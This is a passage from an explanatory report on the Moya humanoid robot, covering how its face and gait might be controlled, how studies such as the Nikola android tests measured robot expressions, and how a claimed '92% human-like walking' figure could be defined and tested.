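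By November, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a method, described in *ROSE*, that skips the generated video. Their robot's head is 19.5 cm in size and has 34 actuators for the face and neck, with cords running from motors at the top and back. The software learns a shared code for facial movement from videos of people, digital characters and the robot. It then converts text or audio directly into that code, and the code into motor commands. The method raised the control rate from 15 to 60 frames per second.

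Fu and colleagues retrained the Columbia method on their own robot for comparison. ROSE's mean lip error was 12 to 22% lower than the Columbia method's on three short clips, all from one actor. Viewers rated ROSE's realism at 3.41 out of 5, against 2.98 for the Columbia method, and its lip movement at 3.78, against 3.40. The paper omits the number of viewers, so it is hard to know how reliable these differences are.

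DroidUp could use any of these methods. New Atlas attributes Moya's expressions to a camera and AI, which would fit either learned control or a set of stored expressions.

### The Nikola tests

The best model for testing Moya's face is a study of Nikola, a childlike android developed at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. In *An Android for Emotional Interaction*, Sato, Namba and colleagues (2022) tested Nikola's individual facial movements, their speed, and the emotions viewers saw in them. Of the 31 earlier android studies they list, 20 reported no validation of the face, and only two tested statistically whether people recognised its emotions.

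A certified FACS coder first watched Nikola make one movement at a time. The coder found all 17 intended action units, but their strength varied widely.

| Maximum intensity | Action units |
|---|---|
| A (trace) | Lip corner puller, lip pucker, lip funneler |
| B (slight) | Outer brow raiser, cheek raiser, dimpler, lip corner depressor, lower lip depressor, lip stretcher |
| C (marked) | Inner brow raiser, brow lowerer, upper lid raiser |
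| D (severe) | Lid tightener, upper lip raiser |
| E (maximum) | Lips part, jaw drop, eyes closed |

Pulling the corners of the lips, the most important movement for a smile, produced only a trace of motion. Opening the mouth and closing the eyes were easier because they require less stretching of the skin. Sato and colleagues left out the nose wrinkler, chin raiser and lip tightener because of the limits of silicone. Kaneko and colleagues' face produced all three in 2026, but only with someone pulling the wires.

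Thirty Japanese adults then looked at photographs of Nikola's face online and chose one of six emotions for each. They recognised all six expressions more often than the 16.7% expected from guessing. They recognised happiness 90% of the time, compared with 98.2% in an earlier study with human faces. Happiness, sadness and surprise were recognised more often than anger, disgust and fear. Nikola's inability to wrinkle its nose may have made disgust harder to recognise.

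Beating chance is a low standard, however. Participants had to pick from a list with no option for "none of these", so some may have reached the right answer by elimination. The photographs also couldn't show any awkwardness in the movement.

To test movement, Sato and colleagues showed another 30 adults videos in which each expression took 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ms to form. Surprise looked more natural the faster it formed, sadness generally looked more natural when it formed slowly, and happiness looked most natural at intermediate speeds. A robot that forms every expression at the same speed will make some of them look less natural, even if each final pose is perfect.

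### What a test of Moya would involve

DroidUp has published no comparable test of Moya, and no outside group appears to have run one. ITBear lists no action units and gives no measurements to support its one-to-one claim.

In a good test, a certified coder who doesn't know which command the robot has received would score each action unit on several copies of Moya, both when new and after perhaps 10,000 smiles. Software can reduce the coder's work. *Facing the FACS* uses it to evaluate action units on a simple robot face. But a program trained on human faces might misread silicone, so DroidUp should check a sample of its scores against the coder's.

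Untrained viewers would then name the emotions in short videos, with "neutral" and "none of these" among the choices. Mixing in videos of a human actor making the same expressions would show how much of the error comes from Moya and how much from the task. The test should include weak expressions, since DroidUp claims Moya can make subtle ones. If viewers can identify only Moya's broadest smile, "microexpression" is misleading even in DroidUp's loose sense.

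Measuring the timing of a movement requires high-speed video. At 240 frames per second, a 200 ms movement spans 48 frames. If the face is 200 mm high and spans 1,000 pixels, a 3 mm movement covers 15 pixels, enough to plot the rise and return of the mouth corner. A small light that flashes when the software sends the command would show the delay before the skin starts to move. Repeating the test at several speeds would show whether fast smiles are smaller than slow ones, which would probably mean the motors cannot keep up.

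### Can a face reveal a feeling?

Even a perfect score on these tests would not settle what expressions mean. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but they also express those emotions in other ways, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

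Later work supports part of that argument. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable expressions. Viewers' judgements also changed when they learned the scenario. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) add in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people express emotion with the whole body.

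The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. Facial movements predicted the average feelings people reported for each video well, and meant largely the same thing across cultures. Expressions in Japan were often more nuanced, and individuals varied widely.

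These findings conflict less than they seem. An average over many viewers can be predictable even when one person's face is not, and Moya would face one person at a time. Suppose 5% of visitors to a reception desk are angry, 30% of angry people scowl, and 5% of everyone else scowls too. Among 1,000 visitors, 15 angry people and about 48 others would scowl, so a robot that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about three times out of four.

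According to ITBear, DroidUp's definition of a fully biomimetic robot includes sensing emotions and responding to them. If a visitor scowls, Moya would do better to ask whether they need help than to record them as angry. It should give more weight to what the visitor says and what has just happened than to their facial expression.

Displaying an emotion is an easier problem. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) distinguishes how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer the feelings behind them, and how others respond to their outward appearance. Moya has no known feelings to infer, so its designers mainly need to know how people respond to its expressions. The Nikola tests partly answer this, but they leave out the situation in which an expression appears. DroidUp could test that by showing people the same gentle smile as a greeting and as a reply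 to someone whose friend has just died, then asking whether it fits.

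## Making the robot walk like a person

Li Qingdu has worked on walking longer than on faces or skin, but reviewers tend to find Moya's walk less convincing than its face. Human walking is hard to copy because gravity drives much of the motion, and a robot that relies on gravity in the same way is always partly falling.

### One gait cycle

A gait cycle runs from when one foot touches the ground to when the same foot touches it again. It includes two steps and takes about 1.1 seconds at an ordinary pace. The heel lands first, with the knee almost straight. The knee then bends 15 to 20° to cushion the landing while the sole comes down, and straightens again as the body passes over the foot.

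The supporting leg acts like an upside-down pendulum. The body slows as the hips rise and speeds up as they fall, so the muscles don't have to supply all the energy for each step. On a rigid leg 0.85 m long, a 0.6 m step would raise the hips by 5.5 cm. People rise slightly less because their knees and ankles flatten the arc.

Next, the right heel lifts and the calf muscles push the body forward and up. By then, the left leg has swung forward to catch the falling body, as described in ASME's *Walking Before They Run*. Once the left foot has taken the weight, the right leg swings. Its knee bends by about 60° to keep the toes just clear of the floor, then straightens for the next heel contact. Both feet are on the ground for about 20% of the cycle.

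When a person walks, the pelvis turns a few degrees to carry the swinging leg further forward and dips slightly on that side. Each arm swings with the opposite leg, which cancels much of the twist the legs give the body. A robot can walk without moving its pelvis or arms this way, but its upper body will look rigid.

### Why many robots walk with bent knees

Keeping the hips level makes balance much easier to calculate, because the body's forward motion then follows a simple linear equation. But a leg long enough to reach the floor at both ends of a step is too long mid-step, when it is vertical, so the knee has to bend. *High Dynamic Bipedal Robot with Underactuated Telescopic Straight Legs* (2024), from Li's university, gives this as the reason two humanoids, Honda's ASIMO and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, walked with bent legs. It lists higher energy use and a less natural gait as the drawbacks.

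How much the knee bends depends on the length of the step. If the thigh and shin are equally long and the hips stay level, the knee is a quarter of a step length in front of the line from hip to ankle at mid-step. The table is based on an assumed leg length of 0.85 m and an assumed 300 N of weight acting along that line.

| Step length | Hip rise on a straight leg | Knee bend needed for level hips | Knee torque at mid-step |
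|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 1.3 cm | 20° | 22 N m |
| 0.45 m | 3.0 cm | 31° | 34 N m |
| 0.60 m | 5.5 cm | 41° | 45 N m |

The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of its torque, so doubling the step length from 0.3 to 0.6 m quadruples the heat in the knee motor at mid-step. A straight leg needs almost no knee torque because the frame carries the weight.

Straight knees also make the hips harder to control. Bending the knee from 0 to 10° shortens this leg by 3 mm, while bending it from 40 to 50° shortens the leg by 28 mm. A robot with straight legs therefore can't quickly lower its hips to absorb a bump. It also lands harder, so *Exploiting Arch-like Foot Structure for Knee-Extended Walking in Bipedal Robots* pairs straighter knees with an arched foot and software that lets the joints give under load.

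Walking flat-footed also helps a robot balance. With its whole sole on the floor, it can use the ankle motor to move the centre of pressure forwards or backwards and correct a small tilt. When it lands on its heel or pushes off, it stands on an edge of the foot and loses most of that control. But without a proper push-off, the hips and knees have to do more of the work, and the steps look like a shuffle.

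*Torque Curve Optimization of Ankle Push-Off in Walking Bipedal Robots* describes a robot whose knees did most of the work and whose ankles did the least, whereas human ankles contribute a large share. The robot's cost of transport, counting only mechanical work at the joints, was 1.06 at 1.3 m/s, compared with 0.33 for people at 1.21 m/s. The human figure seems to measure food energy rather than joint work. If so, counting only joint work for both would widen the gap.

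Letting the hips rise and fall saves some of this energy. *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%* (Nandi, 2026) compared two simulated gaits that differed only in the vertical path of the hips. The gait with human-like hip movement used about 14% less energy per unit of distance, mainly because the supporting knee did less work.

That simulation was two-dimensional, and its robot had only a trunk, two thighs and two shins, so it had no feet to push off with and didn't need to balance sideways. The simulation also counted only mechanical energy. A real knee motor loses energy as heat even while holding a bent leg still, which could make the saving larger. But Moya's computers and heated skin use power however it walks, so the percentage saving in total battery use would be smaller.

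Designers can get some of this benefit while keeping the simple equation. *Kid-size robot humanoid walking with heel-contact and toe-off motion* treats changes in body height as a small disturbance to the level-hip model. In *Walking Pattern Generation Through Step-by-Step Quadratic Programming for Biped Robots*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) limit the body's height and vertical acceleration, then keep the centre of pressure further from the edge of the foot to allow for the error.

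### Passive dynamics and Xingzhe No. 1

Walking takes the least energy when the legs swing by themselves. A straight 0.8 m leg, treated as a uniform rod, takes about 0.73 seconds to swing from back to front. At an ordinary pace, people complete the swing in about 0.45 seconds, partly because a bent leg swings faster and partly because the hip muscles help. At a slow pace, gravity can swing the leg with almost no help from the muscles.

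Li's record-breaking Xingzhe No. 1 used this principle. *Design, Control, and Validation of a Symmetrical Hip and Straight-Legged Vertically-Compliant Bipedal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which Li co-wrote, reports that the robot had only two actuators. Li's team at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications built it on a small budget, using second-hand main motors bought online, according to Huanqiu.

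Guinness World Records classed Xingzhe No. 1 as a four-legged robot. *Quadruped robot made in China walks over 134 km* (Swatman, 2015) reports that it set the record for the furthest distance covered by a quadruped on a single charge, circling a 95.39 m indoor track 1,405 times in 54 hours and 34 minutes. Popular Science's *Chinese Walking Robot Sets Distance Record* likens its design to that of Ranger, the Cornell robot that held the previous record. Ranger's legs worked as an inner and an outer pair, so it stepped like a biped but could not easily tip sideways. Xingzhe No. 1 had two actuators and probably walked the same way. So although the record is good evidence that Li's team could build an efficient walker, it is weak evidence that the team could make a robot balance on two legs.

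Three battery packs held 0.7992 kWh in total, or about 2.88 million joules. Dividing that by 134,030 m gives 21.5 J per metre, and the average power was about 15 W. Ranger used about 28 J per metre, based on NDTV's figures of 0.5 kWh and 65 km.

As a formula, the cost of transport is

c = E / (mgd)

Cost of transport is E/(mgd), where E is the energy used, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the distance travelled. No available account gives Xingzhe No. 1's mass, so its cost of transport is unknown. It would be 0.22 if the robot weighed 10 kg, about the same as Ranger, and 0.11 if it weighed 20 kg.

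Moya's cost of transport is probably several times higher. If a 32 kg robot draws 230 W, the earlier estimate for a light humanoid, its cost of transport is about 1.5 at 0.5 m/s and 0.5 at 1.4 m/s. The slower walk uses more energy per metre because this estimate assumes constant power, which is roughly right for computers and for motors holding a posture. Passive walkers avoid much of that energy use, but they can't stop, turn on the spot or recover from a shove as a receptionist robot must.

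### Planned balance and L03

Tang and colleagues' L03 had to balance on two legs. It was 0.94 m tall, weighed 5.5 kg and had no knees. Its legs lengthened and shortened like telescopes, which let the body stay level without a bent-knee crouch. Five motors near the hips drove the whole robot, and each leg weighed only 680 g. The robot detected when a foot touched the floor by the change in the leg motor's current, so it needed no force sensors in its feet.

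L03's software planned each step with a quantity called the divergent component of motion:

ξ = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v its speed and h its height above the floor. The result, ξ, is the spot where the robot would have to step to come to a stop. If the robot stays on its current foot, the distance from that foot to ξ grows exponentially. For L03, whose centre of mass was 0.76 m high, that distance doubled about every 0.19 seconds.

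To keep walking, the robot puts its foot slightly behind that spot. For steady steps of length s, each lasting T seconds, the right distance is

b = s / (e^(ωT) − 1)

L03 took 20 cm steps at 0.3 m/s, so b was about 2 cm. The robot slows down if its foot lands too far forward and speeds up if it lands too far back. Its actual path stayed within 2 cm of the planned one. An error of 2 cm is about as large as b, so the robot has to keep correcting itself, although Tang and colleagues call this precise.

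The same calculation shows why a light humanoid must be able to step quickly. If a shove pushes Moya to 0.6 m/s and its centre of mass is 0.9 m high, ξ moves by 18 cm. That is probably beyond the end of its foot, so Moya will have to step because leaning against the shove with its ankles won't be enough.

L03 recovered from small disturbances by stepping. Tang and colleagues padded it with foam, hit its leg with an 885 g fitness ball and its trunk with a 260 g volleyball, and made it step on a 10 mm thick carbon-fibre tube. It regained its balance each time, taking two steps after slipping on the tube. These were demonstrations on flat ground, with no count of successes and failures.

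L04, the kneeless robot in *High Dynamic Bipedal Robot with Underactuated Telescopic Straight Legs*, followed in 2024. Each leg had two telescopic bars, one acting as a heel and the other as a toe. The robot could stay upright after a power failure, which would make an emergency stop safer. Neither robot's legs looked human, but DroidUp could have reused the balance calculations in a robot with knees.

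### Learning to walk from human motion

By 2026, most new humanoids learned to walk in simulation. A neural network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the trunk and the desired speed, and sets targets for the motors. Its first movements are almost random, and a program scores each attempt. Over many simulated hours, a process called reinforcement learning makes high-scoring movements more likely.

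To make the gait human-like, designers record a person walking, rescale the movement to the robot's proportions and reward the network for matching it. A typical reward for one joint is

r = exp(−(e/σ)²)

where e is the difference between the robot's joint angle and the person's, and σ sets how strict the reward is. With σ = 10°, a knee that is 5° off scores 0.78 and one that is 20° off scores 0.02. Other terms penalise falling, jerky motion and high energy use. Without a human recording, the network may settle on a crouch or a stamp that scores well and looks strange.

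*Behavior Foundations for Quadruped Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in humanoid control to large collections of human motion recordings and to training robots to track them. The method also works on rough ground. ASME describes a University of California group that trained a controller in simulation, first on a flat surface and then on an uneven one. The real robot could then hike along dirt roads.

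Simulations never match a real robot exactly, so designers vary the simulated friction, mass and motor strength during training. For a tendon-driven robot, they would also have to vary the stretch and friction of the cables. Designers can also combine learning with planning by using a simple gait model to guide the training, as in *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025).

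### Walker II's race and the robots of 2026

Walker II finished third in the Beijing half-marathon in April 2025 in 4 hours and 25 minutes, without a battery swap, according to Tangermann. It averaged 1.3 m/s, about a person's walking pace. Li told Zhang that the team had aimed to finish on one battery and never cared about its ranking. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to the Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). It changed batteries three times and fell once. Only six of the 21 robots finished, so Walker II's result at this public event is respectable evidence of endurance.

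The race showed much less about how human the gait looked. ASME notes that many entries walked unnaturally. Huanqiu says that Walker II's hips and knees move together along human-like curves, and that pressure sensors in the soles and a gyroscope help control each landing. The article, published before a sports event where the robot was due to carry a flag and walk a catwalk, includes no measurements to support the comparison with people.

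According to Zhang, DroidUp says Walker III uses 50% less energy than comparable robots. The company has not published the battery capacity and walking speed needed to calculate the robot's cost of transport.

The 2025 race is also a poor guide to what humanoids could do a year later. In April 2026, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record, as the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports. More than 100 teams competed on a course with over ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026).

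| Robot | Event | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xingzhe No. 1 (four legs) | 134 km indoors, 2015 | 54 h 34 min | 0.7 m/s |
| Walker II | Half-marathon, 2025 | 4 h 25 min | 1.3 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra | Half-marathon, 2025 | 2 h 41 min | 2.2 m/s |
| Honor's robot | Half-marathon, 2026 | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s |

Robots were even faster over short distances. Bolt, a 75 kg humanoid from Zhejiang University and the company JingShi Technology, reached 10 m/s, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). Distance on one charge has improved less. AgiBot's A2 walked 106 km in November 2025, a record for a humanoid, but its team swapped batteries along the way, according to Gizmodo's *Chinese Robot Sets Guinness World Record With 66-Mile Walk*.

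Progress in copying human movement is more relevant to Moya than speed, which matters little for a receptionist. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese company unveils humanoid robot powered by general action foundation model* (2026) describes Titan o1, which copied the arm swing, trunk rotation and step length of an operator in a motion-capture suit. OmniXtreme, a control system from a Beijing institute, lets a robot perform dozens of extreme movements, including backflips, with one learned controller, according to the Beijing government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026).

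Xpeng's Iron is probably Moya's closest rival. TechRadar writes that it walks like a catwalk model, so convincingly that many people suspected a person was inside. Iron's fall in Shenzhen shows that a natural gait isn't necessarily stable. Still, by early 2026 a life-size humanoid could walk much more like a person than Moya does in its published footage.

### The "cerebellar motor control model"

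DroidUp credits a model with Moya's smooth walking and turning, but no known technical source describes the model's inputs, training or method. Werner also found no detailed documentation of the gait and no independent evaluation.

In people, the cerebellum uses signals from the feet to adjust movement, and its interaction with the brainstem is important for coordinating the limbs during slow walking, according to *Recent Advances in Bipedal Walking Robots*. Chinese robotics companies often call their motion-control software a "cerebellum" and their planning software a "brain", whatever methods they use. The term "cerebellum" could describe a planner like L03's as well as a neural network.

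Moya's walking seems most likely to combine planned balance with training in simulation. Li's research group published planned-balance methods in 2023 and 2024, and Li told Zhang that simulated training data was the key to lowering the cost of teaching robots. But Li was talking about robot learning in general, so the remark doesn't establish how Moya learned to walk.

### Why Moya's walk looks stiff

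In the footage, Moya crosses indoor floors with short, careful steps. Tangermann calls the walk stiff and hears the actuators clicking, while TechRadar describes "gingerly shuffling" and slightly jerky movement. New Atlas' reviewer compares it to their own walk in heels. The Asia Business Daily, however, describes the robot's posture as similar to a person's.

DroidUp has not explained this, so the causes below are inferences. The most likely one is cautious control. A company showing an expensive robot to reporters has good reason to choose short steps, flat feet and a low speed, because a fall would make the news. Short steps also reduce the knee bend and torque needed to keep the hips level. The comparison with heels fits this explanation, because high heels make people shorten their steps, bend their knees more and push off less with their ankles.

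Friction and slack in the drive's cables could add to the stiffness. The clicks are weak evidence of this, because a foot landing flat on a hard floor also makes a sharp sound that could easily sound like a click from the leg in a recording.

The silicone skin is unlikely to restrict walking much. Bending a knee by 60° stretches the skin over the front by about 5 cm if the joint has a 5 cm radius. Stretching a patch of soft silicone 20 cm long, 15 cm wide and 2 mm thick by that amount takes a torque of about 0.4 N m, compared with more than 20 N m for supporting the body on a bent leg. Padding is a bigger concern because it is thicker and bunches up behind the knee and in front of the hip, where it could stop the leg from swinging through its full range.

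Moya's upper body may also make its walk look stiff. If the controller keeps the pelvis and trunk still to protect the robot's balance or steady the camera in its head, good leg movement won't be enough to make the walk look natural.

DroidUp could investigate why Moya walks stiffly by running the same controller with and without the robot's skin and padding. If the bare robot walks just as stiffly, the covering isn't the cause. The company could then let the robot take longer steps in a loose safety harness. If the gait becomes smoother, the stiffness in the footage came mostly from the controller keeping steps short to avoid falls, which software can fix without a new body.

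## What "92% human-like walking" could mean and how to test it

Moya could walk stiffly and still score 92%, because some measures of gait don't account for stiffness. DroidUp has not published which measure it used, which people it compared Moya with, or how it ran the test. Depending on which of the common measures is used, a walk that scores 92% could be anything from nearly perfect to visibly wrong.

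### Where the figure came from

The figure was circulating by 5 February 2026, when eWeek reported that Moya's "walking posture reaches 92% accuracy". Tom's Guide's *Meet Moya, the AI that winks, smiles and walks* links its version to footage from the South China Morning Post. Thu Thao and The Asia Business Daily credit Interesting Engineering for their accounts of the robot. The figure's earliest source remains unknown.

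There is no known Chinese-language source for the 92% figure, which is odd for a Shanghai company's most quoted claim. ITBear's long June article repeats DroidUp's claims about the skin, the face and the cables but omits this one. The figure may have first appeared on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app where many companies post announcements, since da Costa credits a picture of Moya to DroidUp's WeChat. It could equally have come from a spoken remark at the unveiling or a loose translation.

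Outlets word the 92% claim differently. TechRadar reports an "accuracy rate of 92%", and New Atlas reports "92% human-like walking accuracy". Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Moya Robot Blurs the Line Between Human and Machine* describes "92 percent similarity to natural human gait". MeinMMO's *Chinese robot generates heat and moves like a human* credits the manufacturer with the claim of "92% accuracy in its movements", which would also cover the arms and face. Da Costa writes without attribution that Moya "achieves" the figure, as if someone had measured it independently.

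These phrases describe different things. Posture is the position of the body at one moment, while gait includes timing. Similarity compares two walks. Accuracy requires a target, which need not be human. If Moya's joints closely follow the angles its software commands, an engineer could fairly call that accurate, even if the commands describe a shuffle. "Accuracy" could also refer to how often a program correctly tells robots from people. If the program identified Moya as a robot 92% of the time, the figure would mean that Moya was usually distinguishable from a person, contrary to what the headlines suggest.

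### Ways to score a walk

Suppose DroidUp did compare Moya's joints with a person's. The usual starting point is a curve for each joint, showing its angle at every point of the gait cycle. Correlation measures whether two such curves rise and fall together:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the human's and Moya's angles at point i of the cycle, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over the cycle. The result is 1 if the curves have the same shape, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the other upside down. Correlation doesn't measure how large the movement is or whether the whole curve is too high or too low.

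The root-mean-square error does reflect those differences. It squares the gap between the curves at each point, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives a typical error in degrees. Dividing this error by the range of the human movement and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a percentage.

Another option is to draw a band around the average human curve, wide enough to include most healthy people, and measure how much of the cycle the robot's curve spends inside it. This allows for normal variation, but it treats a joint just outside the band the same as one far outside.

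Clinics use more developed scores for patients with walking problems. The Gait Profile Score, which Richard Baker and colleagues introduced in 2009, combines the root-mean-square errors of nine angles at the pelvis, hip, knee, ankle and foot. The result is an error in degrees, so lower is better, and people without walking problems typically score about 5° or 6°.

The Gait Deviation Index, published by Michael Schwartz and Adam Rozumalski in 2008, uses the same nine curves. It condenses them into 15 features and measures how far the patient's gait is from the unimpaired average. A score of 100 is average, and every 10 points below that is one standard deviation. A score of 92 would be an excellent result for a robot, since about one in five unimpaired people would score lower. But the index is not a percentage, and neither clinical score includes the arms or upper trunk, where much of Moya's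 stiffness may lie.

The last option is to ask people how human the walk looks. This comes closest to what DroidUp's customers care about, but the answers depend on who is watching, what the robot looks like and what else the viewers have just seen.

### Four faulty knees

A simplified example of knee motion shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a person's knee angle follows a sine wave with a 60° range, 30° either side of its average. A real knee curve is less regular, but the sine wave makes the arithmetic easy.

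If Moya's knee makes the same movement but lags by 23° of phase, the correlation is cos 23°, or 0.92. The lag is about 6% of the cycle, or 70 ms when a cycle takes 1.1 seconds. The gap between the curves is also a sine wave, with a peak of 2 × 30 × sin 11.5°, or 12°, and a root-mean-square value of 12/√2, or about 8.5°. One minus 8.5/60 gives a score of 86%.

Now suppose the knee has perfect timing but bends only half as far. The correlation rises to 1.00 because the two curves have the same shape, but the error grows to 10.6° and the percentage score falls to 82%.

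The table adds two more faults and a human band that is assumed to extend 10° either side of the average curve.

| Fault in the robot's knee | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | One minus error over range | Share of cycle in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 23° of phase late | 0.92 | 8.5° | 86% | 63% |
| Bends half as far | 1.00 | 10.6° | 82% | 46% |
| Stays 20° too bent throughout | 1.00 | 20.0° | 67% | 0% |
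| Does not move, held at the average angle | Undefined | 21.2° | 65% | 22% |

A cautious humanoid takes small steps on bent knees, so it is likely to have the second and third faults, and correlation doesn't detect either. The percentage score can also mislead, because a knee that never moves still gets 65% (last row).

Some methods also barely penalize the late knee. *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024) tests two versions of dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one movement in time until it best fits another. Ordinary time warping would remove nearly all of a steady 23° lag. That helps when checking whether a robot made the right gesture, but timing is a large part of what makes a walk look natural.

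A company can also choose which joints to include. If the hip and knee each have a correlation of 0.96 and the ankle has 0.50, the average is 0.81, but leaving out the ankle raises it to 0.96. If DroidUp's figure comes from a measurement at all, it is most likely a correlation for a few leg joints, because high values are easy to reach that way, but this is only a guess.

### The missing human score

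Even if the measure were fully described, readers would need to compare the 92% with the score that two different people get against each other. No two people walk alike, so that score would also be below 100%.

On the table's percentage scale, 92% corresponds to an error of 4.8°. If healthy people's knee curves typically differ from the average curve by 5°, an ordinary person would also score 92% against that average. Two such people would typically differ from each other by about 7° and score 88%, so a robot that scored 92% against one of them would match that person more closely than the other person would. But if the people in the comparison differed from each other by only 2°, they would score 97% against each other, and a robot scoring 92% would be well outside the group.

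How far a walk falls short of a human one depends on the measure. The late knee is 8% short by correlation, 14% by error and 37% by the band, all for the same movement. The "8% shortfall" that New Atlas mentions therefore doesn't mean that Moya has covered 92% of the distance to a human walk, because no such distance exists. The shortfall also isn't proportional to the fault. Halving the knee's lag from 23° to 11.5° raises the correlation from 0.92 to 0.98, which removes three quarters of the shortfall.

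A single percentage also doesn't show where the robot's walking goes wrong. For example, a robot that walked perfectly for eleven steps and stumbled on the twelfth would get about 92% of its steps right.

### How little movement people need to see

In the early 1970s the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to the main joints of actors and filmed them in the dark. Viewers saw scattered dots in a still frame, but saw a person walking once the dots moved. Johansson later found that a fifth of a second of film was enough for them to see this.

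Viewers can also tell walkers apart this way. In 1977 James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski filmed six friends with markers on their joints, and the friends identified each walker 38% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their identifications were far from reliable, but all six walked normally, so they must have used differences within the normal human range. A robot could therefore keep every joint inside that range and still look odd, for instance if its hip and knee don't move together the way a person's do. Conversely, someone with a limp may fall outside the range without looking like a robot.

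This is a good reason not to rely on joint angles alone. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, a paper on computer-generated movement, warns that common evaluation metrics do not match human perception well. It instead uses a program trained on human judgements.

The body performing the movement also affects those judgements. In *Reality Check* (2026), viewers rated computer-generated gestures on different avatars. The differences they saw between kinds of motion depended on the avatar, although the motion itself had a much larger effect. A 2007 study by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues found that viewers were less inclined to call a movement natural when the animated character looked more human. If that carries over to robots, Moya's realistic skin would make its walk seem less natural than the same gait on a metal robot.

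### How human other humanoids look

Two studies from 2026 give examples of published figures for human-like walking. In *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the Unitree G1, a popular Chinese humanoid, with 22 adults at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s. The robot ran Unitree's own walking software, which was trained partly by imitation.

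The G1's hip and knee angles usually had correlations above 0.8 with the human curves. Feng and colleagues then combined all the leg and pelvis joints into one score, giving joint angles a weight of 0.5, torques 0.3 and power 0.2. That score was only 0.42 to 0.59 at the five speeds they report. A marketing department could therefore accurately describe the same robot as more than 80% human-like or less than 60%, depending on which measure it used.

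The torques and power show faults that can't be seen in the angles. The G1's knees did much more of the work of moving the body than human knees do, while its ankles pushed off too weakly. Its legs also shared the work unevenly. The difference between left and right was more than ten times the human figure at 0.5 m/s, but less than twice the human figure at 1.5 m/s.

The robot generally did worst at slow walking, and Moya walks slowly in its published footage. If DroidUp measured its 92% at a brisk pace or in a simulation, the figure could overstate how human-like Moya's walking is when visitors see it.

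Feng and colleagues' comparison also has weaknesses. The people walked on a treadmill, while the robot walked on a floor. The G1 is about 1.3 m tall and the people averaged 1.7 m, so the same speed is relatively faster for the robot. Scaled for height, 1 m/s for the G1 is closer to 1.14 m/s for a person. The study reports human values for symmetry but not the waveform score one person would get when compared with the others.

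In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had viewers judge how human-like movements looked. They collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoids, with about half of the humanoid clips coming from simulation, and transferred all the movements onto the same plain, computer-generated body. Thirty people rated each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human). The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the rest.

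| Action | People | Real humanoids | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 3.23 |

Human walking got 78% of the maximum score, because viewers who expect to see some robots will mistake some people for robots. A score of 92% on this scale would be 4.6, well above what real walkers received. The humanoids' walking got 52% of the maximum, or 67% of the human score, so even here the percentage depends on whether the comparison is with the maximum or with human walking.

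The standing result is more surprising because the gap was wider than for walking. People shift their weight and sway even while waiting, so a machine that freezes between steps may be recognizable as a robot. A test of Moya that covered only steady walking would miss this.

Most of the real robots in the study appeared at public events in 2025, and the best ones have since improved. In a separate check, Xpeng's Iron averaged 4.36, above the human average for walking, which fits reports that people thought someone was inside it. But this result covers only one robot outside the main set of clips, and the software that converted the videos was designed for human bodies, so it may have smoothed out some of the robots' odd movements.

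### A fair test of Moya

DroidUp or, better, an outside laboratory could settle the question in a few weeks. It would need at least 40 healthy adults within a few centimetres of Moya's height, wearing the same flat shoes as the robot. It should exclude anyone whose recordings DroidUp used to train Moya, because otherwise the test would partly measure how well the robot reproduces its training data. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026), which simulates human walking, takes a similar precaution by keeping its human reference curves out of the training reward.

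Moya and the human participants should walk on the same floor, at Moya's normal speed and at two faster speeds if the robot can manage them. People find it hard to hold an exact speed without a treadmill, but lights that switch on in sequence along the walkway could pace them. The laboratory should report Moya's normal speed separately, because having people walk as slowly as the robot hides one of the most obvious differences between them.

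Motion-capture cameras would track reflective markers on both the people and the robot. Moya's own encoders would be easier to use, but if they sit on the motors, they won't measure the stretch in the cables. The markers would show how the limbs actually moved, though the markers can shift a little on padding and human flesh.

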